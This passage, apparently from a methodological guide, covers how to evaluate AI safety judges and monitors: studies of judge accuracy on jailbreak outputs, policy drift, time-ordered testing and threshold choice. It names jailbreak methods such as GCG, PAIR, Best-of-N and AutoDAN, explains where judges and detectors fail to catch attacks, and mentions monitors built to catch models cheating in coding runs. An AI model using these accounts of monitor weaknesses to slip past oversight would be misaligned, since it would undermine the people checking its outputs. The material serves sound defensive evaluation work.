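Judges that read a model's hidden states, such as PGuard, face a further problem, because updating the model can change those states even where the text stays the same. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, tried to measure how much change such a classifier can tolerate. They trained a logistic regression to detect toxic comments from a language model's embeddings (lists of numbers that represent each text), then added artificial disturbances to the test embeddings. The AUC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50, but the classifier's mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so a team that monitored confidence alone could easily have missed the failure.

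The team describes the disturbance as about 1 degree, or 2% of the embedding's length. That does not fit the formula given for the main kind of disturbance, which adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every coordinate. With 896 coordinates, the noise has a total length of about

0.02 × √896 = 0.60

The embedding has a length of 1, so noise of this size would turn it by about 31 degrees. The experiment therefore does not show that tiny changes can break a classifier. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not test a real update, which may behave differently. Retraining and retesting this kind of judge after each update still seems sensible, because a new version may represent harmful text differently.

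### A Coin Flip for Safety

The largest recent test of judges on changed outputs is *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a March 2026 preprint from the Technical University of Munich and the Montreal research institute Mila. It concludes that safety judges perform only slightly better than chance when they score attacks on language models.

They drew 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and sent them to four models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 27B and Qwen3 32B. They used five methods:

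- Direct prompting sends the request unchanged, with repeated sampling.
- GCG appends a string of characters that an algorithm has optimised to get a compliant answer.
- GCG-REINFORCE adds a judge's verdicts to that optimisation.
- PAIR has another language model revise the request repeatedly.
- Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request and keeps the output that a judge considers most likely to be harmful.

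An automatic judge, StrongREJECT, scored every output. People labelled only the outputs that scored above 0.5, using a five-point scale from outright refusal to full compliance, and the researchers counted level 3 (partial compliance) and above as harmful. An answer could count as harmful even if its instructions would not work. The researchers labelled 2,370 outputs themselves and hired labellers for another 4,272. When the researchers checked 90 assignments completed by the hired labellers, they agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless labels.

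The two batches add up to 6,642, the total in the abstract, so the figure of 6,442 elsewhere in the paper must be an error. The paper describes the data as 1,437 harmful outputs (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but 1,437 is 22% of the total. The percentages must be swapped, rather than the counts, because the paper reports that the number of outputs falls with each step up the scale. If only 1,437 outputs were at the two harmless levels, level 2 could hold at most 718. The three harmful levels could then hold at most 2,154 in total, far fewer than 5,205.

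With the percentages corrected, people agreed with only about 22% of the StrongREJECT flags they reviewed. The paper's description of the data as "relatively balanced" suggests a better result for that judge.

The researchers then tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. For the comparison by attack and model, they selected 2,746 outputs, half harmful and half harmless for each combination, so guessing would be right half the time.

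Accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model. On direct prompts, the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 27B. Outputs from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge overall. Adjusting the threshold would not have helped much, because JailJudge's AUC on Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG.

Accuracy also varied across individual requests and across categories of harm, such as cybercrime, harassment and misinformation. The paper gives the average accuracy over all 100 requests as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Accuracy was 70% on the 41 easiest requests, which the researchers released as a more reliable benchmark. But they chose the 41 using the same outputs they used to measure accuracy, so the 70% is probably too high.

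These errors matter most for attacks that make many attempts. Evaluators usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its outputs. With the false positive rate in the running example, 1.02%, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 harmless outputs is

1 − (1 − 0.0102)^100 = 64%

This assumes that errors are independent, but a judge is likely to repeat its mistakes on similar outputs. Even so, an attack that makes thousands of attempts has many chances to find an output that fools the judge. In one of the paper's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. That adjustment corrects for false alarms but not for harmful outputs the judge missed, which also matters when correcting other reported rates.

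### Why the coin-flip result does not apply to all outputs

The near-chance accuracy comes from a set of outputs that were unusually hard to judge. StrongREJECT had flagged all of them, so every harmless output in the set was a false positive for that judge. The set had few of the plain refusals that most judges classify correctly.

The running example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose an evaluator tests a second judge on the 260 outputs that the first judge flagged, of which 160 are unsafe and 100 are safe. The second judge flags 150 of the unsafe outputs and 80 of the safe ones, so it classifies 94% of the unsafe outputs and 20% of the safe ones correctly. At these rates, its accuracy on equal numbers of safe and unsafe outputs would be 57%.

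Suppose the new judge also flags 10 of the 40 unsafe outputs and 20 of the 9,700 safe ones among the other 9,740. Its totals are then 160 true positives and 100 false positives, the same as the original judge's. On the full log, it has a recall of 0.80, a false positive rate of 1.02% and an accuracy of 98.6%, yet it looks only slightly better than chance on the selected outputs.

The example assumes that the judges make similar mistakes, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* contains evidence that they do. When three judges were all wrong about an output, the fourth judge's accuracy fell well below its average, to 17% in one case.

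Studies that selected outputs differently found much higher agreement with people. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), three people labelled 100 answers from a reasoning model, and the sample was not limited to answers a judge had flagged. Qwen3Guard agreed with the majority label on 95. The test used ordinary prompts rather than adversarial attacks, which probably also made the answers easier to judge.

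The human audit in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* falls between these results. It covered 240 outputs, chosen to include many on which automatic judges disagreed. Llama Guard matched the human label on 102 of the 132 clear cases, or 77%. The comparison excluded the other 108 outputs, which were ambiguous or only partly compliant.

Borderline answers may also have lowered the scores in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Its labellers counted incomplete instructions with heavy caveats as harmful, but the HarmBench classifier's rules exclude vague or very short instances. Some of the classifier's apparent errors could therefore reflect different definitions of harm. Random labelling mistakes are a less likely explanation because a check of the hired labellers found only about 5% disagreement.

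Labelling only flagged outputs can also make a judge look too good. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) checked GPT-4o-mini, used as a prompted judge, against human labels on 100 outputs it had flagged and 100 it had passed. The human labellers agreed with 99 of the flags but found 13 unsafe outputs among the 100 it had passed. Labelling only the flagged outputs would have given a precision of 0.99 without revealing those 13 misses.

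The way *A Coin Flip for Safety* selected outputs does not undermine its warning about attack success rates, because those rates depend on flagged outputs. In the attacks the paper studied, a StrongREJECT flag was weak evidence of harm. But the result does not show that judges are right only half the time on all model outputs, and the study cannot measure how many harmful outputs StrongREJECT missed.

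### When the definition of unsafe changes

Judges that take a written policy as part of their input can fail to apply changes to that policy. Alloula and colleagues tested 13 such judges, three of them trained specifically for safety, on revised policies. One policy classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another classed every mention of a safety-related topic as unsafe, even a request for help. On prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average, although the new policies required them to change more than 15%. Accuracy fell by up to 0.15.

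The judges did about equally well on the original policy whether or not they saw it. They had apparently learned a similar definition in training, so their high agreement with human labels did not show that they were following the instructions. When the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed all mention of safety, the judges made more than twice as many changes in response to the revised policies. Misunderstanding the new rules therefore can't explain most of the failure. The revisions were more extreme than most companies would make. The main tests used users' requests, although the team found a consistent pattern for model outputs.

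Training can make a judge more responsive to its written policy. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a judge trained on the same examples under many policies, with the label recalculated each time. An unsafe example becomes safe if the developers narrow the relevant rule or add an exemption, and a safe one can become unsafe if they widen it. The judge can't fit all these labels by memorising which content is unsafe.

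A developer who has only one new policy can retrain the judge on records labelled under it. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested classifiers that had originally learned other definitions, and retraining improved all of them. The training and test data came from the same collection, which may account for some of the improvement.

Lu and colleagues avoid retraining by storing the policy in a library of labelled cases. Their system summarises a new post, finds the 16 most similar cases and counts each one that is similar enough as a vote for its current label. If none is similar enough, a person reviews the post. After a policy revision, moderators change the labels in the library. They still have to find all the affected cases, because any they miss will count as votes based on the old policy.

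## Splitting the log by time

A time-ordered split puts the older records of a log in the training set and the newer ones in the test set, so that every test record is later than every training record. The argument for it has four steps:

1. Developers train a judge on outputs that already exist and use it on outputs that come later.
2. Later outputs differ from earlier ones because of drift.
3. A random split draws records from every month for both sides, so the judge trains on outputs from the same weeks, models and attacks as its test records.
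4. The resulting score therefore shows how well the judge handles a period it has already seen, while its users need to know how it will handle the next one.

Suppose a model first appears in the log in September. If a random split puts 80% of the records in the training set, the judge trains on about 80% of that model's outputs. When another model first appears after the judge is deployed, the judge will have trained on none of its outputs.

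The second step is an empirical claim that may be false for a particular log. If nothing drifted, the two splits would give about the same score. A developer can check this by training on the same number of records under each split and comparing the scores.

The first step has exceptions too. Suppose an evaluator has a finished log of 50,000 outputs and wants to know how many are unsafe. People label all the answers to a random tenth of the prompts, and a judge trained on those labels classifies the rest. Because the judge won't be used on later outputs, a random grouped split of the labelled records is the right test. A time-ordered split would measure how well the judge works on later outputs, which the evaluator doesn't need to know, and would probably give too low a score.

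A time-ordered split is also useless if the log covers only a few days. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, a 2026 review, points out that a single snapshot can't show drift under any split. A developer with such a log can still hold out whole models or sources, but needs later data to learn how the judge's performance changes over time.

### Rules and evidence from malware detection

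The method comes largely from research on malware. Published F1 scores of up to 0.99 had made detecting malicious Android apps look like a solved problem. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) retested two published classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. An extended *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) used 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018 to compare DREBIN with DeepDrebin, a neural network that takes the same inputs. About 10% of the apps in each collection were malicious.

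Both teams ran ten-fold cross-validation, which mixes all the years. They then ran a time-ordered test, training on data from 2014 and testing on every later year. The table shows F1 scores.

| Classifier and data | Cross-validation | Time-ordered |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, apps up to 2016 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid, apps up to 2016 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| DREBIN, apps up to 2018 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| DeepDrebin, apps up to 2018 | 0.84 | 0.36 |

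Malware comes in families of closely related programs. Cross-validation puts members of the same family in both the training and test sets, as it does with near-copies in an evaluation log. This helps the classifier on the test set, but it won't have that help with families that first appear after training.

Drift explains only part of the difference. In the larger study, each round of cross-validation trained on about 233,000 apps, while the time-ordered test trained on fewer than 60,000. DREBIN's F1 also averaged 0.75 in the first three months after training, before the apps had much time to change, so about 0.10 of the drop from 0.85 appeared almost immediately. The smaller training set and the loss of related apps may account for that early drop. The yearly average then fell from 0.72 in the first year to 0.51 in the second and 0.39 in the third and fourth. Those later figures don't apply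 to someone who replaces the classifier every few months.

The size of the effect also depends on the field. Kan and colleagues found that performance on malicious PDF files stayed stable over ten weeks of testing, with an average F1 of 0.97. They suggest that these files may be easier to identify, or that ten weeks may be too short for drift to show. The malware results are a good reason to test AI judges in time order, but a developer can't use them to predict how large the drop will be.

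Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions for a realistic test:

1. Every training record must be earlier than every test record.
2. Within each test period, the positives and negatives must come from the same dates.
3. The test must have a realistic base rate, which the next section discusses.

The second condition matters for judges because developers often combine an old attack collection with recent ordinary traffic. If the unsafe outputs date from 2023 and the safe ones from 2026, a judge can learn to tell them apart by year, which is another form of the source shortcut.

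Violating the second condition can raise or lower the score. When Pendlebury and colleagues took malicious and harmless apps from different periods, DREBIN's F1 rose from 0.58 to 0.77 and MaMaDroid's from 0.32 to 0.65. In the larger study, the same kind of mismatch lowered DREBIN's F1 from 0.47 to 0.30 and left DeepDrebin's almost unchanged.

### The area under time

A time-ordered test gives a score for each month. To compare classifiers over a whole test, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced the area under time, or AUT:

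AUT(f, N) = 1 / (N − 1) × Σ [f(xₖ) + f(xₖ₊₁)] / 2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1

Here *f* is a measure such as F1, *N* is the number of test periods, and f(xₖ) is the score in period *k*. The formula averages each pair of neighbouring scores and then averages the results. If F1 is 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 in four successive months, the pairs average 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the AUT is 0.6. *DRMD* (2025), a later study of malware detection, uses this measure and the three conditions.

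The AUT measures the average level of the scores but not whether they rise or fall. It would still be 0.6 if the four scores were reversed, or if the judge scored 0.6 every month. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) therefore also reports a slope, which is the median of the changes per month between every pair of months. For the falling series above, the slope is −20 percentage points per month.

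The AUT also does not weight periods by the number of records they contain. A month with five unsafe outputs counts as much as one with 500, except that the first and last months get half weight. Pendlebury and colleagues attribute part of a drop at the end of their test to the small number of apps in the last three months.

The length of the test can change which classifier looks best. In the 2018 study, a neural network had an AUT of 0.64 over two years, against 0.58 for DREBIN. In the larger study, the neural network DeepDrebin also led DREBIN over the first two years, by 0.64 to 0.61, but over four years DeepDrebin had 0.49 and DREBIN 0.50. A developer should therefore choose a test length close to the time the judge will stay in service without an update.

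### Cutting a ten-month log

Suppose a log runs from January to October, with 5,000 outputs a month, 2% of them unsafe. The developer wants to know how a judge would have performed if it had been deployed on 1 September. Reviewers need up to a month to decide on a label.

| Period | Use | Outputs | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | Training | 30,000 | 600 |
| July | Validation | 5,000 | 100 |
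| August | Gap | 5,000 | 100 |
| September and October | Test | 10,000 | 200 |

The test set is the 10,000 outputs of the running example.

The developer has to choose which timestamp to split on. The output's date is usually the right one, because it determines when the judge would have scored the output. The label's date also matters, because the developer can't train on a record before it has a label. If the split is at 1 September, an output from March that was labelled in October falls in the training period, but its label didn't exist at the time of the split.

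A test set based on output dates can contain many answers from familiar models, because testers may still be running a January model in October. To answer the narrower question of how well the judge handles new models, the developer should include only answers from models released after the cutoff date in the test set. The training records must still be earlier than the test records.

Dates in a log can be wrong, so Kan and colleagues advise using the most reliable timestamp available and discarding records with impossible dates. They checked their own dates against independent reports for about 25,000 apps and found no mismatches within the period they studied.

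Some logs contain another date, in the instructions that the tested model receives before each conversation. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) found that changing only this date could make up to 32% of previously successful jailbreaks fail. Some unusual dates raised one small model's refusals of harmless prompts from 6% to 18–22%. Recording this date separately helps developers avoid mistaking a change in the test set-up for a change in the models.

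Leaving August out of the training data reproduces the delay in labelling. On 1 September, the labels for July are final but many of those for August are not. If the developer trained the judge on August's outputs with their final labels, the training data would include the results of reviews that had not yet taken place. For the same reason, the training labels should be the versions that existed on 1 September. The test labels can include later corrections because the judge is not trained on them. Financial modellers face a similar problem when a label depends on later prices, and they remove training records whose labels overlap with the test period.

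Labels can take much longer than a month to settle. Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that antivirus programs' verdicts on a file become stable after about a year, and they ended their collection in 2016 to allow for this. But their first condition orders only the apps by date, not the labels. They trained on apps up to December 2014 and began testing in January 2015, so some of the training labels probably come from verdicts made during the test period.

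The validation set should also come after the training data. If the developer sampled it at random from January to July, its outputs would closely resemble the training outputs, and the judge might give the unsafe ones unusually high scores. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe validation outputs could then catch far fewer in September. A stricter split would also leave a gap before July, which would remove another month of training data.

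Next, the developer looks for groups with records on both sides of the cut, such as answers to one prompt in both March and September. As with any grouped split, the developer removes these records from the test set if the judge is meant for new prompts, but keeps them if the same prompts will recur in use. The developer can also report recall with and without these records.

The developer could instead remove the earlier relatives from the training set. This keeps all 200 unsafe test outputs but leaves less data for training the judge. It is the better choice when unsafe test outputs are scarce and training records are plentiful.

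Finally, the developer reports each test month as well as the total.

| Test month | Unsafe | Caught | False alarms | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 100 | 86 | 45 | 0.86 | 0.656 | 0.745 |
| October | 100 | 74 | 55 | 0.74 | 0.574 | 0.646 |
| Both | 200 | 160 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.615 | 0.696 |

The monthly figures suggest that recall in November may be lower than the 0.80 a user would expect from the last row alone, although two months are too few to establish a trend.

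### Repeated forward testing

A developer can get more test results from the same log by repeatedly moving the cut forward, each time training a new judge and testing it on a later month.

| Round | Training | Validation | Gap | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January to April | May | June | July |
| 2 | January to May | June | July | August |
| 3 | January to June | July | August | September |
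| 4 | January to July | August | September | October |

July is a test month in the first round, a validation month in the third and a training month in the fourth. This is legitimate because each judge is tested only on records later than its own training and validation data. But if the developer changes the training method after seeing July's score, July has become validation data for that method. The safest approach is to settle the method on the earlier rounds and check the October score only once.

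In this table the training set grows every month. A rolling window instead drops the oldest month whenever it adds a new one. This keeps training compute steady and removes labels from old policies sooner, but it can discard the only examples of a rare attack. Comparing the two on the earlier rounds would show which works better for a given log.

The four rounds measure how well a judge performs if the developer retrains it every month, but not how a single judge's performance changes over time. To measure that, the developer tests the first-round judge, without retraining it, on July, August, September and October. Comparing its October results with those of the fourth-round judge shows how much the retraining helped.

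After the last test, most developers will want to retrain on the whole log, since the newest records are the most like next month's. The retrained judge is untested. It will probably do better than the tested one, but more data doesn't guarantee this. In *RH-Detect*, training on five other sources made a judge worse on the sixth. Retraining can also shift the scores, so the old threshold may give different error rates.

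To report scores honestly, the developer can either release the tested judge unchanged with its score, or release the retrained judge and say that the published scores belong to earlier judges made by the same method. In the second case, it's sensible to run the old and new judges side by side on the next month of labelled outputs before switching.

Retraining on the validation data before the final test doesn't cause this problem. Kan and colleagues used the last four months of 2014 to choose the share of malware in the training set, then trained on all of 2014 with that share. They tested the resulting classifier on apps from 2015 onwards, so their scores are for the final version.

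### Ten months of attacks on chatbots

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) applied time-ordered testing to jailbreak detection. Its detectors classify users' prompts rather than models' outputs. The data run from February to December 2023 and contain 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts. The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a record of real conversations with chatbots.

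About 900 of the jailbreaks come from online forums and communities, and the team checked them by hand. The team simulated the other 3,000 using 76 templates from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which attacks worked. They drew ten templates for each day. On average, half the draws favoured the templates with the most votes, and half favoured those gaining votes fastest. The team then added a different harmful request to each jailbreak that lacked one, so that a detector couldn't succeed by memorising the requests.

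The team trained the main detector, a version of Llama-3.2-3B, on the first month of data. At first it missed 0.2% of the jailbreaks, but nine months later it missed 5.5%. At those rates, the judge in the running example would miss less than one of 200 unsafe outputs at first and 11 nine months later. The effect is clear but much smaller than in the malware studies.

The team also retrained the detector every week. In one version, the team trained it on the correct labels for all the new prompts. In the other, they used labels from the previous week's detector as if they were correct. They tested each new detector on the following week's prompts. The table shows recall over the whole period, with thresholds set for two false positive rates.

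| Training | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| First month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Weekly retraining on correct labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly retraining on the detector's own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

The detector's own labels worked as well as correct ones, which the team attributes to slow drift. When attacks change gradually, last week's detector still recognises most of this week's attacks, and training on these new examples helps it recognise the next small change.

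These results are less certain than 3,900 jailbreaks would suggest, because many of the jailbreaks share a template. Two of the 76 templates were never drawn, so the 3,000 simulated attacks contain about 40 copies of each remaining template on average. Many copies of a template fall on both sides of the cut, differing mainly in the harmful request. This is somewhat realistic, since people do reuse popular jailbreaks, but it hides the miss rate on new ones. If half of the last month's attacks reused templates from the first month and the detector caught all of those, it must have missed 11% of the others, or 27.5% if four fifths were reused.

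Repetition can also exaggerate drift. The collection has about 390 jailbreaks a month, so a miss rate of 5.5% means about 21 misses. A popular template could appear that many times in a month, so a single unfamiliar one could account for the whole increase in misses.

The choice of timestamp may also have made the attacks look newer than they were. The team dated each template to the day it had the most net votes and ignored its earlier use. A real developer might have collected examples before that day.

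A more serious weakness appeared when the team tested the retrained detector on GCG and AutoDAN, two methods in which an algorithm writes the attack. The collection contains no examples of either, so weekly retraining could not have prepared the detector for them. Among the attacks that succeeded in getting a harmful answer, it caught 10% of those from AutoDAN and 14% of those from GCG.

Piet and colleagues built a second detector for such cases. When a prompt gets a harmful answer, the detector replaces the harmful request in it with ten others and sends each new version to a language model. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, it treats the original prompt as a jailbreak. It caught 51% of the successful AutoDAN attacks and 79% of the successful GCG attacks. On the main collection it caught 95.9% of successful jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, so it was less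 accurate than the retrained detector on familiar attacks.

The team assumed that the correct label for a given prompt never changes, so the study's results don't cover policy revisions. The study also leaves open how well a judge of outputs would cope with new models' styles of answering, which don't affect a detector that reads only prompts.

### Retraining against drift

The main work in retraining is labelling. Kan and colleagues measured the effect of different amounts of labelling. Each month, they chose the apps the classifier was least certain about, added their correct labels and retrained it. The last two columns show the AUT for F1 over four years.

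| New labels over four years | DREBIN | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1,993 (1% of apps) | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 10,052 (5%) | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 50,355 (25%) | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 201,490 (all) | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The first 1% of the labels brought nearly half of the improvement from labelling everything. The team cites an estimate that an average company can label 80 files a day. At that rate, labelling all the apps, as in the last row, would take almost seven years, so a company with only four years could not finish. Labelling the 25% in the row above would take less than two years.

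With full monthly retraining, the scores come close to the 0.85 and 0.84 from cross-validation. Cross-validation therefore estimated performance fairly well for a classifier retrained every month with complete labels, but very poorly for one left unchanged for four years.

Self-labelling avoids the cost of labelling by hand but needs enough correct labels to start with. When Piet and colleagues began with one week of correct labels instead of a month, the self-trained detector had a recall of 97.5% at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 98.0% for a detector they never updated. Retraining the self-trained detector less often made it worse. When they retrained with correct labels, recall stayed between 99.7% and 99.8% whether they did so weekly, monthly or every two months.

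Concentrating on uncertain cases also failed without correct labels. Retraining on the half of the prompts about which the detector was least certain gave a recall of 97.8%, compared with 99.8% for retraining on all of them. Uncertain cases helped the malware classifiers because correct labels exposed the classifiers' mistakes. A detector is most likely to be wrong on the cases it is uncertain about, so if it labels them itself, it trains on its own errors. If a developer can get only a few human labels, the uncertain cases are good ones to label.

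A retrained judge should also still catch old kinds of unsafe output. Kan and colleagues mention antivirus companies that want to check this, but leave open how to design the test. One simple option is to keep some records from each past period out of all training and score every new judge on them. Reports should give this score alongside the forward-test score, because familiar attacks are easier to catch. Pendlebury and colleagues found that DREBIN had an F1 of 0.76 on apps older than its training data, compared with 0.58 on newer apps.

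### The price of a time-ordered test

A time-ordered test keeps the newest records, which may be the most useful, out of training only temporarily. Developers can retrain on everything afterwards, as long as they don't attach the old score to the new judge. They can also measure how much the newest records help. In the ten-month log, they could train one judge on records through June and another on records through July, then test both on October's outputs. If the two do equally well, holding back a month makes little difference. If the later judge does much better, the outputs are changing quickly, and a random split would have been especially misleading.

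Unsafe test outputs are often scarce. The example has 100 a month, so each additional miss lowers that month's recall by one percentage point. Removing groups that cross the cut leaves even fewer unsafe outputs. Dividing the test into weeks would leave about 25 in each, too few for a useful F1. The developer can use longer periods or label more outputs from the test months. Adding unsafe outputs from an old attack collection would increase the count but break the rule that positives and negatives come from the same dates.

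A single cut also gives only one estimate, which depends on what happened just after the cut. The test will be harder if a new model arrived in September, but it will miss a model that arrived in November. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) calls favourable cases "lucky splits" and recommends testing over rolling windows, much as cross-validation averages over several random splits.

DREBIN's results show how much a score can depend on when the classifier is tested. In successive three-month periods of the last year, its AUT for F1 was 0.40, 0.43, 0.55 and 0.14. Someone who happened to test it in the third period would have concluded that it was recovering. Repeated forward tests would have exposed the variation, though their scores aren't independent, because the rounds share most of their training data. Four similar scores are therefore weaker evidence of stability than similar scores from four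 separate logs would be, and a developer should publish the lowest score along with the average.

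## Choosing the threshold and reporting precision and recall

After training the judge, the developer has to choose a threshold before looking at the test set. A lower threshold catches more unsafe outputs but also flags more safe ones. The table gives invented results for the ten-month log's July validation set, which has 5,000 outputs, 100 of them unsafe.

| Threshold | Unsafe caught | Unsafe missed | False flags | All flags | Precision |
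|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 55 | 45 | 5 | 60 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 | 72 | 28 | 18 | 90 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 84 | 16 | 46 | 130 | 0.65 |
| 0.4 | 91 | 9 | 139 | 230 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 96 | 4 | 404 | 500 | 0.19 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 catches 12 more unsafe outputs and adds 28 false flags, while lowering it from 0.4 to 0.2 catches only 5 more and adds 265. Each additional catch brings more false flags at the lower thresholds because the last few unsafe outputs score about the same as many harmless ones.

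Jiang and colleagues measured this trade-off for their monitors of cheating in coding runs. They set each threshold on half of the test problems and measured recall on the other half, then swapped the halves and averaged the results. The table shows recall at three false positive rates.

| What the monitor reads | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal states during writing, eight highest-scoring tokens | 0.791 | 0.920 | 0.988 |
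| Internal states during writing, averages and last tokens | 0.825 | 0.931 | 0.982 |
| 22 features of the final code and tests | 0.440 | 0.746 | 0.936 |
| Word frequencies in the final code and tests | 0.709 | 0.834 | 0.883 |

Over all test runs, the 22-feature monitor has an AUC of 0.981 and the word-frequency monitor has 0.933. But at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the word-frequency monitor catches 71% of the cheating, while the 22-feature monitor catches 44%. AUC covers every possible threshold, including ones nobody would use because they flag a third of all safe outputs. Recall at a low, stated false positive rate is more useful for choosing between judges.

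### Setting the threshold from a budget or from costs

If people read every flag, their time limits how low the threshold can go. Suppose the reviewers can read 130 flags a month. In the July table, 0.6 is the lowest threshold that fits this budget. With N outputs a month, recall r, false positive rate f and base rate b, the expected number of flags is

N × (rb + f(1 − b))

The developer needs the formula when the validation set has a different base rate from real use, for example because they added unsafe outputs from an old collection. They can't simply count the flags in such a set and scale up.

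A judge can get worse while staying within the budget. In the two test months of the example, it raised 131 flags and then 129, but recall fell from 0.86 to 0.74 as false flags replaced correct ones.

Reviewers could instead read the 130 highest-scoring outputs each month. This fixes the workload, but the threshold then varies from month to month. If the number of unsafe outputs doubled to 200, a threshold of 0.6 would flag about 213 outputs, and reviewers who stopped at 130 would leave about 83 of them unread.

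A judge that blocks outputs automatically needs no reviewers, so the developer has to weigh missed unsafe outputs directly against false flags. Suppose one miss is as bad as 10 false flags. The weighted total of errors at 0.6 is then 16 × 10 + 46 = 206, the lowest of any threshold in the table. If a miss is as bad as 50 false flags, the best threshold is 0.4, with a total of 589. The threshold of 0.6 remains the best of the five as long as a miss is between about 2.3 and 13.3 times as bad as a false flag, so the developer needs only a rough estimate of that ratio.

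Decision theory offers a shortcut if the scores are accurate probabilities. The judge should flag an output whenever

score > cost of a false flag / (cost of a false flag + cost of a miss)

If scores were accurate probabilities and a miss were as bad as 10 false flags, the best threshold would be 1/11, or about 0.09. The best threshold according to the example's validation counts is much higher, at 0.6, because its scores aren't accurate probabilities. Only 7 of the 100 outputs scored between 0.4 and 0.6 are unsafe, so a score near 0.5 corresponds to about a 7% chance that an output is unsafe. A developer who hasn't checked that scores match the actual rates of unsafe outputs should use the validation counts to choose the threshold.

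In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read the internal states of Gemini 2.5 Flash, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes judge users' prompts rather than the model's outputs. For each probe, the team chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on validation data. The weights reflected how serious each error was, with 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts and 5 for missed attacks.

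These weights apply to rates with very different denominators, so a tenfold weight on the false positive rate does not mean that one false positive counts ten times as much as one missed attack. Suppose a million prompts include 1,000 attacks. One percentage point of missed attacks is then 10 prompts, and one percentage point of false positives is 9,990. Even with the tenfold weight on false positives, one missed attack counts as much as about 100 false positives. If attacks are rarer, the same weights make each missed attack count for more.

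The published test errors fit a weight of 2 for missed attacks, not the stated 5. With a weight of 5 and the same thresholds, Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a prompted judge, would drop from second to fourth among the 16 classifiers compared. The paper also lists the separate error rates, so readers can recalculate the ranking with other weights.

A developer can use two thresholds instead of one and send any case that scores between them to a slower judge. Kramár and colleagues did this with a probe, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the slower judge. Passing about 8% of the prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone, though the error bars were wide.

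*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that Anthropic uses to guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe that needs little computation sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system refuses 0.05% of all traffic, so only about one escalated exchange in 110 ends in a refusal. Such low precision is acceptable here because a false flag from the probe only adds some computation. It would be unacceptable in a judge that blocks answers by itself.

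### Choosing on the test set

The bias from choosing on test data grows with the number of candidates. Suppose ten judges all have a true recall of 0.80, and a developer tests each on 200 unsafe outputs. Chance typically moves each result by about 3 percentage points, so the best of the ten will score about 0.84 on average. The best of 100 such judges will score about 0.87. With 2,000 unsafe outputs instead of 200, the best of 100 would average about 0.82. These figures assume independent errors, but judges tested on the same outputs share many mistakes, which reduces the bias.

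Choosing only the threshold on the test set usually does less harm, because neighbouring thresholds flag nearly the same outputs, but it still tends to inflate the judge's measured performance. If a developer lowers the threshold until the judge catches 190 of the 200 unsafe test outputs, that choice fixes the measured recall at 0.95, while the true recall could easily be 0.93.

Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. The version with the lowest test error often did much better on the test set than the one they kept, so choosing by test error would have made their results look considerably stronger. Part of this gap may be due to the data rather than luck, since the validation data lacked some kinds of prompt that the test set contained, such as very long ones. The team suggests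 that a better mix of validation data might have led to a better choice.

The same team tried about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The system optimised the validation error, and the team believes that much of the early improvement came from exploiting random variation. The resulting designs improved on the starting design by less on the test set than on the validation set. The team could detect this gap only because the search had not used the test set.

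Some reuse of test data is hard to avoid, and small amounts may do little damage. Kramár and colleagues compared their two-threshold systems on the test data, which they defend by saying they varied only one parameter. Cunningham and colleagues combined pairs of classifiers by averaging their scores, and chose the weights that gave the lowest attack success rate on the test set. For their best pair, equal weights did almost as well, so choosing weights this way can't have inflated the result much. They also had people attack the final system about 198,000 times, which provided evidence that hadn't influenced the weights.

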